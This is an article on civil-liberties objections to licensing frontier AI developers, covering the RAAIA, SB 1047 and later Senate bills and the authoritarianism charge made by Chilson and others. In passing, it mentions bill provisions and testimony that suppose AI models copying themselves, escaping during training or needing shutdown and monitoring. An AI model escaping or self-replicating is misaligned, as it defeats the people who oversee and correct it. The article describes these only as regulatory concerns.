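# Civil-liberties objections to licensing frontier AI developers in the United States, 2023 to 2025

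## The proposed bills and the charge against them

Between 2023 and 2025, US lawmakers and advocacy groups proposed requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to get government permission, or to certify that their models were safe, before training or releasing them. Supporters pointed to existing rules of this kind for drugs, aircraft and banks. Critics, many of them libertarians, called the proposals authoritarian. They objected that publishing software would require an official's consent, and that the agencies in charge would have emergency and investigative powers with few checks.

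The criticism centred on two bills. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) was a model bill for Congress from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) got much further, passing the state legislature before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### Models, thresholds and kinds of rule

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which determine how it responds to an input such as a question. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which computers adjust them repeatedly while processing huge quantities of text and other data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and change its behaviour with some further training, known as fine-tuning. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI,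 which makes ChatGPT, told the Senate in written testimony in May 2023 that the company shared the weights of its most powerful models only with its partner Microsoft. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, and they cannot take these models back once they are released.

A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined the term more narrowly as a highly capable general-purpose model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute. Bills therefore tend to measure the computation used in training, counted in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOPs. Encode Justice, an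 advocacy group that backed the bill, estimated that such a model would cost $100 million or more and said that none was yet public. Its letter appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

Much of the argument depends on which of several forms of control each bill used. A licence, or permit, is permission that a developer must obtain in advance from an official who can refuse it. Without it, the activity is unlawful even if no harm follows. Registration is weaker because the developer must tell the government what it is doing but need not wait for approval. With self-certification, the developer judges for itself whether it meets a safety standard, signs a statement that it does, and proceeds. It can be punished if the statement was false or careless. Liability after the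 fact requires nothing beforehand, but the developer pays if its model causes harm.

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop expression before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. If publishing a model counts as expression, a licence to publish looks like a prior restraint, while a lawsuit over damage the model has already done looks much less like one. Actual bills mix different types of regulation. The RAAIA combined permits with civil liability and criminal penalties. Under the early text of SB 1047, developers certified their own safety findings to a state office under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general could sue those who broke the rules.

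### The calls for licensing in 2023

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned three witnesses about AI. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each for two or three rules they would make if in charge. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman's first proposal was an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences and enforce safety standards. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for the ability to copy itself. Gary Marcus, a professor, asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a product reached a hundred million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

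When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for the technology, Altman replied that the licence was for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), not for the models of the time. He wanted start-ups, individual researchers and the open-source community to be free to proceed under a different framework. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest boundary would be an amount of computing power, and that a list of dangerous capabilities would be more accurate but harder to write. In his written testimony he made a softer request, asking the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements".

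The law firm Pillsbury reported that senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing. Quartz's coverage of the hearing, *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*, said in parentheses that it was unclear how licensing would fit with the First Amendment, which protects computer code as speech.

*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose participation did not commit their employers. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a licence to release a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one, since thieves can steal a model before release and developers often use one internally first. They cited experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens, which already require certification or registration, as precedents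 for control at the development stage. They thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where other methods seemed inadequate, and said that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a framework without that caution on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). It called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, and the regime would cover models already in use. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) gives GPT-4 as an example and extends the licensing requirement to models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. Developers would have to register, maintain programmes for risk management, testing and incident reporting, and submit to audits. The framework was a five-paragraph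 statement of principles, and it left open whether the body could refuse a licence to a developer that had all these programmes in place.

The newsletter writer Brian Chau published an early reply to this line of thinking, *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, in From the New World. He read *Frontier AI Regulation* as a competent plan for putting AI companies under government control that would work unless legislators, voters or courts stopped it. The paper, by Anderljung and colleagues, had named three problems: models gain unexpected abilities, are hard to make safe once in use, and spread quickly. Chau considered these all synonyms for freedom. He thought the proposed measures were unconstitutional because the First Amendment protects code, but he did not trust that to stop determined officials.

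Chau's essay overstates its case in places. He claimed that the authors openly wanted regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, but they list capture among the dangers and suggest remedies, such as a waiting period before former regulators may work for those companies. He also granted that rules aimed at AI and hardware companies would at least leave out normal users, which is hard to reconcile with a title about totalitarianism. His suspicion of the large developers has more merit. OpenAI kept its best weights closed, so limits on open release would have affected it little, and Altman, its chief executive, was asking for a licence that its competitors would need too. Two years later his position had changed, and he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

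### The two bills

The first of these bills, SB 1047, was written by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. He had earlier put forward a framework bill, SB 294, with safety testing, disclosure to the state and liability for foreseeable harm (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*). As introduced, SB 1047 required developers to make safety determinations before training a model and set up a Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology to oversee them (DLA Piper, *California’s SB-1047*, 2024). Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, call it the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models.

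In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode Justice; Economic Security California Action, which wanted to reduce the dominance of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the AI market; and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a group that researches AI risk.

The RAAIA was a model bill, a text that an outside group writes in the hope that a legislator will take up all or part of it, and it had no sponsor in Congress. In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk and that the government must be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency. The bill therefore provided for permits, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protections, emergency powers, and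 a new federal agency led by an Administrator appointed by the president.

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act*, a web page dated 11 March 2024, describes the bill as corresponding to "Line of Effort 4" in the Action Plan that Gladstone AI released the same day. Gladstone was a four-person firm that wrote reports and briefed officials on AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. TIME reported that the plan would have required developers to get government permission to train and deploy models above a certain threshold, and that its recommendations included that the authorities urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time as a penalty.

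The State Department had commissioned the plan under a $250,000 contract, but *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) states on its opening page that the views are its writers' own and not the government's. CAIP did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the plan's 284 pages. The connection is good evidence that two advocates of regulation wanted similar things, but it is not evidence that the federal government had adopted either text.

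FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the votes on SB 1047. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* page gives the date of the revised federal bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | DLA Piper |
| 9 April 2024 | CAIP announces the RAAIA | Center for AI Policy |
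| 21 May 2024 | The California Senate passes SB 1047 | FastDemocracy |
| 28 August 2024 | The California Assembly passes SB 1047 | FastDemocracy |
| 29 September 2024 | SB 1047 returns to the Senate with the governor's veto | FastDemocracy |
| 29 April 2025 | CAIP releases the RAIA | Center for AI Policy |

Phillips-Robins and Singer recount that after the veto of SB 1047, several state legislators turned to transparency rules, partly because of the fight over the bill. The debate over licensing continued. In 2026 the Center for American Progress called the Trump administration's "voluntary" framework a de facto licensing regime, although the executive order behind it disclaims one.

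### The charge of authoritarianism

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the RAAIA an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, called it "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation I've read in my entire policy career". *RTFB*, a long and mostly sympathetic reading of the bill by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes both statements. Chilson then developed the charge, and extended it to California, in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. The five parts of the charge concern speech, discretion, emergency force, surveillance and escape from review.

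Duffield's objection is about speech. Applying the First Amendment term "prior restraint" to the RAAIA assumes that the Constitution protects a model, or the act of publishing one, as expression. Chau assumed the same. Chilson's essay contains no First Amendment argument. He complained that companies would need permits "before developing software", but he was objecting to the body that would issue them.

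Much of the Reason essay is about the discretion the bills would give officials to decide without fixed rules. Chilson wrote that the RAAIA's agency could attach arbitrary conditions to a permit and could halt research if a permitted model proved too competent. He counted more than 30 variations of the word "reasonable" in SB 1047 and argued that the Frontier Model Division would decide what the word meant. A developer, he wrote, would have to "prove a negative to a hostile regulator" by showing that its product could never cause critical damage.

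Chilson called the RAAIA's emergency powers "dictatorial." As he read them, the Administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months without anyone else's approval. Once the president declared an emergency, the Administrator could also seize and destroy hardware and software, post guards at facilities, and call on the FBI and federal marshals.

Some objections concerned surveillance. The RAAIA would have created a registry of high-performance AI chips, and Chilson warned that anyone who sold or even gave away one without the required form would commit a crime. He added that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users. SB 1047 raised a related concern because it would have required cloud computing companies to check on their customers. Phillips-Robins and Singer mention fears of surveillance and of business information passing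 between competitors.

Chilson accused CAIP of using "tricks" to insulate the Administrator from future administrations, the courts and Congress. He cited a clause that made rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen, a constraint on the standard judges apply, short deadlines for appeals, and an exemption from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's new rules. The agency would also fund itself through fees and fines, which in his view gave it a reason to levy them and weakened congressional control of its budget.

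In Reason, Chilson also made an argument about motive, linking both bills to the money and organisations of effective altruism. The movement tries to do the most good per dollar, and part of it regards human extinction through AI as a leading danger. Chilson brought in Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he said had called for the bombing of "rogue" data centres, and the disgraced cryptocurrency financier Sam Bankman-Fried, but he did not name either man as a drafter of either bill. These associations may explain why someone wanted the powers in the bills, but the reach of those powers depends on the bills' text.

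Chilson's objections to the RAAIA can mostly be checked against its clauses, but his objections to SB 1047, the only one of the two bills with a real prospect of becoming law, depend heavily on predicting how officials would behave. He admitted that SB 1047 used milder language but argued that its vagueness would have a similar effect.

### Critics, defenders and their interests

Cato and *Reason* are libertarian institutions and could be expected to oppose a new regulator of almost any industry. Business groups had a more direct stake and made different arguments. In letters that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April 2024, the Chamber of Progress warned that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers, and a coalition that included the Association of National Advertisers warned of a patchwork of inconsistent rules. Neither quoted passage mentions authoritarianism or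 free speech.

The other side included organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, such as CAIP, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. The committee's list of SB 1047 supporters also includes Gladstone AI, several AI companies and a district council of iron workers. Chilson predicted that people like the bill's authors would staff the new California office, which would give the safety movement an interest in its creation, but he offered no evidence beyond the affiliations. Senator Scott Wiener presented the final bill as a "light touch" measure in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

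Mowshowitz shared CAIP's fears about AI and accused Duffield of crying wolf, but he conceded that Chilson had a strong point about one clause on congressional review and wanted the clause deleted. In a letter to the editor of *Reason*, Jason Green-Lowe called Chilson's essay "deeply misleading" and disputed three of its claims: that the RAAIA broadly regulated harmless systems such as weather forecasting, that it forced all open-source projects to track their users, and that the Administrator's emergency powers could last six months without the president's approval. He did not address the chip registry, the limits on judicial review or the question of speech.

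## Federal permits to train and release AI models

The RAAIA would have made it a crime to train or release some AI models without a federal permit. A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would have written the permit criteria, and judges chosen by its Administrator would have ruled on applications. Most software developers would not have needed a permit, because the bill sorted AI systems into tiers of concern and required permits only for the upper tiers.

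### Tiers of concern

The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers, according to Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause review. Low-concern systems, initially defined as those whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP, faced no restrictions. Medium-concern systems met or exceeded that threshold and had a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose a major security risk, such as speeding up work on bioweapons or cyberattacks. High-concern systems already had such a capability or were at or very near the frontier of AI development. A developer could therefore need a permit for a model because it was among the most advanced, even if nobody had found it dangerous.

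The draft left the top tier, for extremely high-concern systems, largely undefined. The agency would have had 12 months to define it and 30 months to set conditions for deployment. It was to consider whether mathematical proof existed that a system would reliably do what people intended, and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought no system powerful enough to belong in this tier could pass such tests with existing methods. He read the clause as a ban on deployment, with a threshold that officials would set later.

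The 10^24 threshold was a hundredth of SB 1047's, and even Mowshowitz, a supporter of such regulation, thought it should be higher. The Administrator also had to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by 1 September each year and fix any inadequate ones. Mowshowitz pointed out that, under this wording, officials had to look for thresholds that were too lax but not for ones that had become unnecessary. The bill's rulemaking provisions also favored tightening the rules over loosening them.

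Developers of medium-concern systems did not need a permit, but they had to register a training plan in advance. The plan listed the developer, the maximum computation it would use, the system's purpose, its final scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) that the agency selected, and the location of the training, including any cloud services. The developer had to test the system every month during training. If the system scored 80% on any benchmark listed in the bill, the developer had to stop training and report the result, and the system became high-concern.

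### Permits, scores and panels

Under the bill, a high-concern system needed four permits. The hardware permit covered a particular collection of machines, and a developer who substantially added to them had to apply again. The training permit covered a particular system with the features declared in the application. A third permit let the developer possess one set of weights. The deployment permit covered the final version of the model and a specific set of users, and a substantial change to either required a new application. Mowshowitz saw the logic of separating these stages but worried about how many applications a company would file in ordinary business. He also could not tell what counted as a new "feature". The bill had a grandfather clause for systems that already existed.

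The agency would score each application against rubrics, or lists of criteria. The hardware rubrics would cover customer checks, cybersecurity and protection against physical theft. To train a model, a developer would have to state the maximum capabilities it intended, explain why these were safe, offer a theory of how capabilities would develop, and have plans to halt if the theory proved wrong and to stop the model from escaping during training. The deployment rubrics would include evidence that the model was "robustly aligned", a way to trace its use, a plan to monitor it and shut it down, and the risk that it could copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. The agency could also demand outside audits, limits on computation, watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI output) or liability insurance.

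Three human officials, whom the bill called "AI Judges", would be drawn at random to decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. They would have 60 days, though the bill allowed for the agency having too few staff to meet that deadline. The panel could approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. A refused applicant could appeal to a standing board, which could reconsider the whole case from the start, and then to the courts.

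Mowshowitz thought this structure protected the wrong side. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst error. He thought the worst error in licensing was approving a dangerous model, yet companies got several chances. A reader commenting on a repost of his review, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, doubted that judges should decide licence appeals and preferred that technical experts decide them, with a judge making sure the process was fair.

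### An example: a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company plans to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a general-purpose model that will be some way behind the frontier. This is five times the initial threshold, so the model starts in the medium tier. The company registers its plan, including that amount as its compute ceiling and the benchmark scores it expects.

If training takes five months at a steady pace, the company uses 10^24 FLOP a month. It tests the model each month. Suppose the model's best score is 45% after two months and 68% after three, and training continues. If the model finishes at 78%, the company can release it without a permit.

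Now suppose the model scores 82% on one listed benchmark after the fourth month. The company has to stop with a fifth of the run left, tell the agency and apply for permits for its hardware, its training and its weights. If it files all three applications at once and the panels meet their target, it waits two months. It then finishes training in one more month. The deployment permit applies to the final version of the model, so the company can apply for it only after training ends, and it waits another two months. It can release the model five months after the halt instead of one.

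That is the quick route, with no requests for revisions and no appeals. The company would also start at a disadvantage, since one scoring factor was an applicant's demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities and this company would be applying because its model had turned out more capable than it expected. After getting its permits, it would have to apply again before adding features it had not declared or offering the model to a substantially different group of users.

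### Discretion and reputation

The clauses partly support Chilson's complaint in Reason about arbitrary permit conditions. The bill listed kinds of precaution that the agency might require, but ended with an open category for others. The agency had to explain any decision not to require a listed precaution, which gave officials a reason to ask for more. The bill also didn't set a passing score. Mowshowitz imagined a company that buys a lot of expensive hardware, tries to score well on everything and then waits, without knowing what will decide whether it gets a permit.

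Mowshowitz objected most sharply to a scoring factor that considered an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans. He concluded that following the rules would not be enough to entitle a developer to a permit, and that officials could refuse applicants they disliked, giving Elon Musk as a possible example. Newcomers would also be at a disadvantage because they have had less time to earn a reputation.

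The bill included some protections against favouritism. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Judges would be assigned to panels at random, so nobody could steer a case to a particular judge. But the Administrator, a presidential appointee, would appoint all the judges and oversee the scoring rules, so random selection would do little to protect a company that the whole administration disliked. Courts could correct some abuses, though a refusal based on reputation is harder to prove wrong than one based on a failed security test. If releasing a model counts as speech, the First Amendment also limits how much discretion a licensing official may have.

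Later critics also warned of political retaliation. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably punish companies that were out of political favour, and that the risk was especially high for a product people use to create expressive content. Cato opposes most regulation of this kind, but the left-leaning Center for American Progress had a similar fear about the Trump administration. It described the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as an implicit threat to all future frontier models.

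The Anthropic case makes the fear of retaliation more credible, but it also complicates the argument against licensing, because the administration acted without any permit law for AI. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and appeals might have protected the company better, as long as its reputation was not one of the criteria.

### The case for flexible standards

Supporters of broad discretion argued that nobody knew in 2024 which tests a model should have to pass in 2027, and that Congress is slow to amend technical laws. CAIP's bill therefore gave the agency power to update definitions and scoring rules. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, doubted that any framework could adapt to so many unknowns without powers broad enough to risk overreach. Robins conceded that the bill relied heavily on top officials embracing its purpose.

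Mowshowitz also argued that a company with good lawyers can satisfy the letter of almost any technical rule while defeating its purpose. If officials may not consider whether a company is acting in good faith, the rules have to work even against companies acting in bad faith, which makes them much stricter for everyone. On this view, lighter rules for responsible companies require some personal judgement about applicants.

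*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on three federal regulators as precedents for approval in advance: the Federal Aviation Administration for certification, the FDA for control over development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for accident prevention. The paper defends government approval for training a model, releasing its weights and offering access through an API, the interface by which other software uses the model. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a model will be safe to release, before they began to develop it. The RAAIA's training rubric similarly required developers to state the capabilities they intended a model to have and explain why these were safe.

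These arguments are stronger for some kinds of discretion than for others. An agency needs flexibility to change a cybersecurity test as attacks improve, but it does not need to consider whether officials think well of the applicant. Mowshowitz himself wanted more of the rubrics to be clear, hard requirements rather than factors to score, though he still thought officials needed broad discretion to respond quickly to new risks.

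A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* objected that the bill tried to do too much at once. The commenter counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal legislation, and argued that if the system failed, nobody could tell which of them had caused the failure.

### Weather models and open-source projects

Chilson wrote in Reason that the agency would govern a wide range of systems, "from weather forecasting to weapons". CAIP's Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models and similar ones.

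Mowshowitz described a fast track instead. Developers of certain specialised systems could apply without a fee, using a form of less than two pages. The listed examples included weather forecasting, self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. If his description is right, "exempt" was too strong for a weather model that otherwise needed a permit, because its developer still had to submit the form. Chilson's version was more misleading in practice, because a weather model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would normally have been low-concern and free of restrictions, and a larger one could have used the short form.

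Critics also said the list was too generous. Mowshowitz argued that the fast track should depend on what a system could do rather than what its developer intended it for, and he thought image generators could be dangerous. Robins worried that a model trained for a narrow purpose, such as predicting supply and demand, might have to learn so much about the world that it became generally powerful.

The dispute over open-source projects is harder to settle. Chilson wrote in Reason that these projects would have to track their users and ensure that each one had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe denied that the bill required all of them to track users. He added that they would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly, so as not to disadvantage open approaches.

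Neither addition resolves Chilson's objection, because a project exempt from fees could still have to identify its users. The clause on open-source systems, as Mowshowitz reported it, required officials to weigh the benefits of open collaboration against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model after release. It also required them to assess each open-source system against all the rubrics rather than decide automatically. Mowshowitz joked that the rest of the clause was about whether a project might be acceptable if it were not really open source. His description would fit a provision that favoured projects for restricting access to verified users with a good reason. If that is what the clause said, Chilson mistook a factor in an applicant's favour for a requirement on every applicant.

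Not every developer would have needed a permit, because small projects fell below the tiers that required one. But Chilson was close to right about the practical effect on high-concern models. Under the rubric for weights, developers got credit for knowing their customers' real identities, and the rubric for deployment called for traceability and a means of shutting the system down. A developer that lets anyone download its weights cannot provide any of these. Mowshowitz calculated that a high-concern model released this way would fail five of the eight deployment considerations, and he saw no way for officials to approve it under any reasonable version of the rubrics. He thought this was the right result. Someone who values open release could accept his analysis and oppose the bill because of it.

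### Criminal penalties

Felonies under the RAAIA carried 10 to 25 years in prison, according to Mowshowitz. A developer committed a felony by training a model after the agency had rejected its application, knowingly violating the conditions of a permit, knowingly making false statements in an application, fraudulently promising safety precautions, or defying an emergency order.

Misdemeanours carried sentences of six months to a year, plus fines. They included using or improving a frontier model without a permit, recklessly failing to meet a requirement, submitting an application known to be incomplete or misleading, and deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to avoid scrutiny.

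Mowshowitz disliked that a company expecting a refusal would be safer not applying. In the example above, if the company ignored its 82% score and kept training without applying, those responsible would risk a year in prison. If it applied, was refused and kept training, they would face at least ten years. He also thought that rigging a benchmark score amounted to lying to the regulator and should be a felony. He was comfortable with the long sentences themselves, because prosecutors would have to prove that a defendant knowingly broke the rules or defied an order.

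The misdemeanour of *using* a model without a permit may be the more troubling provision for civil liberties, because it could apply to somebody who ran a copy of a high-concern model but had no part in training it. The government could also prosecute the agency's employees for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform their duties under the act, as Chilson noted in Reason.

### Private auditors in the 2025 bill

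CAIP changed the design in its second model bill, the RAIA. Independent auditors would examine a frontier system and certify that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophe (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

Private auditing took the first technical judgement away from government officials but left them the final decision. A hostile administration could still hold up a company with a favourable audit by asking for more evidence, but a court or a journalist could compare that demand with the independent expert's finding. Private auditors also have a conflict of interest if they depend on the companies they examine for future business.

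The RAIA also applied to far fewer developers. It exempted anyone who spent less than $1 billion on training, and anyone who made narrow AI with limited applications. If cost rises in proportion to computation, Encode Justice's minimum of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP implies about $5 million for the run in the example, so the RAIA would have exempted the company. The same run used five times the initial 10^24 FLOP threshold in the 2024 bill, the RAAIA, which would have required the company to register and test every month. The exemption for narrow AI also gave weather models the clear protection that Green-Lowe had claimed for them the year before.

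The Center for AI Policy called the RAIA "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing in mid-2025, and described it as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. The center offered to help any congressional office that wanted to take up only part of the bill.

### Two Senate bills

Senators introduced two bills that would impose duties on developers before they release a model. On 19 December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI safety office in the Department of Commerce. On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal, who had called for licensing in their 2023 framework, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy administer its requirements.

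| | RAAIA | S. 5616 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation that triggers duties | 10^24 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Permit to train | Yes, for high-concern systems | No | No |
| Grounds for blocking release | A low score on the agency's rubrics | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk | Failure to take part in testing or hand over materials |
| Time for a decision | 60 days | 90 days | No limit set |
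| Heaviest penalty | 10 to 25 years in prison | Up to 10 years in prison | A fine of at least $1 million a day |
| Source | Mowshowitz | U.S. Congress | U.S. Congress |

Under S. 5616, the government would design a test, and the developer would run it on its own model and send in the results. The head of the office, an under secretary of commerce, could then review how much the model would help a person create one of the listed threats, compared with what that person could do without a frontier model. The government could not require tests for any other kind of risk. If the under secretary prohibited a release, the developer was entitled to an explanation and a second review, and could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

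These terms address much of the complaint about discretion. Officials had a short list of risks and a standard rubric that they had to send to Congress, and an applicant's reputation was not among the grounds for refusal. Under the RAAIA, a developer of a high-concern model could not proceed until officials approved, whereas S. 5616 banned a model's release only after the under secretary had prohibited it. The bill did not forbid release during a review, although the Secretary of Commerce could have set timelines by regulation.

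The objection to government control over publication still applied to S. 5616, because the bill counted releasing an open-source model as deployment. An official could therefore have forbidden a developer to publish its model's weights, and anyone who knowingly published them anyway would have faced prison. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

S. 2938 would have required developers to take part in government testing and, on request, provide their code, training data and model weights. They could not have released a model without complying, but the Department of Energy would have had no power to block a model for doing badly in the tests. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, described the scheme as placing "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency and predicted scrutiny from civil-liberties advocates and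 industry. The word "approvals" is not quite accurate, but officials could have delayed a release by asking for more material, because the bill did not define what taking part meant or set a date by which testing had to end.

A blog that follows security legislation argued that the duty to supply information and the fines made S. 2938 "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one (Chemical Facility Security News' *Review*, 2025). The bill's text gives some support to this prediction. It would have required the Secretary of Energy to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, including licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The department would also have had to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". However, Congress would have had to pass a new law to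 adopt any of these ideas, and even a change to the 10^26 threshold would have needed its approval. The programme would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Hawley and Blumenthal presented S. 2938 as a protection for civil liberties, and the bill listed "significant erosion" of civil liberties among the incidents that the tests should look for. Its clause on handing over materials is harder to reconcile with that aim, because it would have let the government obtain the weights and training data of every covered model, including unreleased models. S. 5616 required its office to set up procedures to protect proprietary and sensitive information, but S. 2938 had no such clause. According to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, the bill had not reached a floor debate.

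## The safety certifications required by SB 1047

California's SB 1047 relied on developers to certify the safety of their own models instead of requiring permits, but critics thought this would work much like licensing. How well their claims hold up depends partly on when they made them, because legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024.

Chilson's essay in Reason is undated, but Green-Lowe called it recent in his reply of 8 July 2024. Chilson described a bill that had passed the state Senate and was moving through the lower house, so he probably used the text of 5 June or one of the two revisions that followed within a month.

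### A developer's duties under the June text

A developer first had to work out whether the bill applied to it. The 5 June version on FastDemocracy defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of computing that would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer estimated the cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable. Earlier versions had no dollar figure but also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the computing threshold.

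Before training a covered model, a developer could decide that the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". The developer needed "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A hazardous capability was one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a model that would be crimes if a human committed them; and other grave threats of similar severity. A developer could also claim the exemption if its model would be no more capable than an exempt model or a smaller, plainly harmless one.

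The developer then had to send the new Frontier Model Division a certificate explaining its reasoning, under penalty of perjury. If the judgement was an honest mistake, the developer still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties for models without an exemption.

Those duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would count as reassuring, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to address the risk that someone would fine-tune the model to make it dangerous, and meet any further criteria in the Division's guidance. The developer had to send the Division a copy, review the protocol every year, and report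 changes within ten business days.

The text also required developers to "refrain" from training or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause one of the listed disasters. The Assembly committee thought this wording too weak because "refrain" might mean only trying not to do something. Its amendments instead prohibited developers from using or releasing such a model.

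After training, the bill required the developer to test the model again to see whether it qualified for the exemption, and to certify the method and results. If the model did not qualify, a senior executive had to sign a certificate of compliance every year, again under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail. Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. Another clause, which had no obvious connection to safety and was gone by August, required them to publish a uniform price list for commercial access.

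The Division could not reject any of these documents, and developers did not have to wait for a reply. They could submit the certificate on the final tests up to 30 days after releasing the model. SB 1047 therefore combined self-certification with a ban on releasing models that carried an unreasonable risk. The developer first decided whether the ban applied to its model, though a court might later disagree.

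### The dispute over perjury

The certificates led to the most alarming claim about the bill, that programmers could go to prison for failing to foresee how strangers would use their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes a version of this claim to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that campaigned against SB 1047. Another critic imagined the Division jailing developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research.

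Senator Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that a wrong prediction about a model or harm caused by the model would not be perjury either. He was right about the law, since a California prosecutor must show that the defendant stated as true something they knew was false. As Brookings pointed out, this is hard to prove, and perjury charges are rare.

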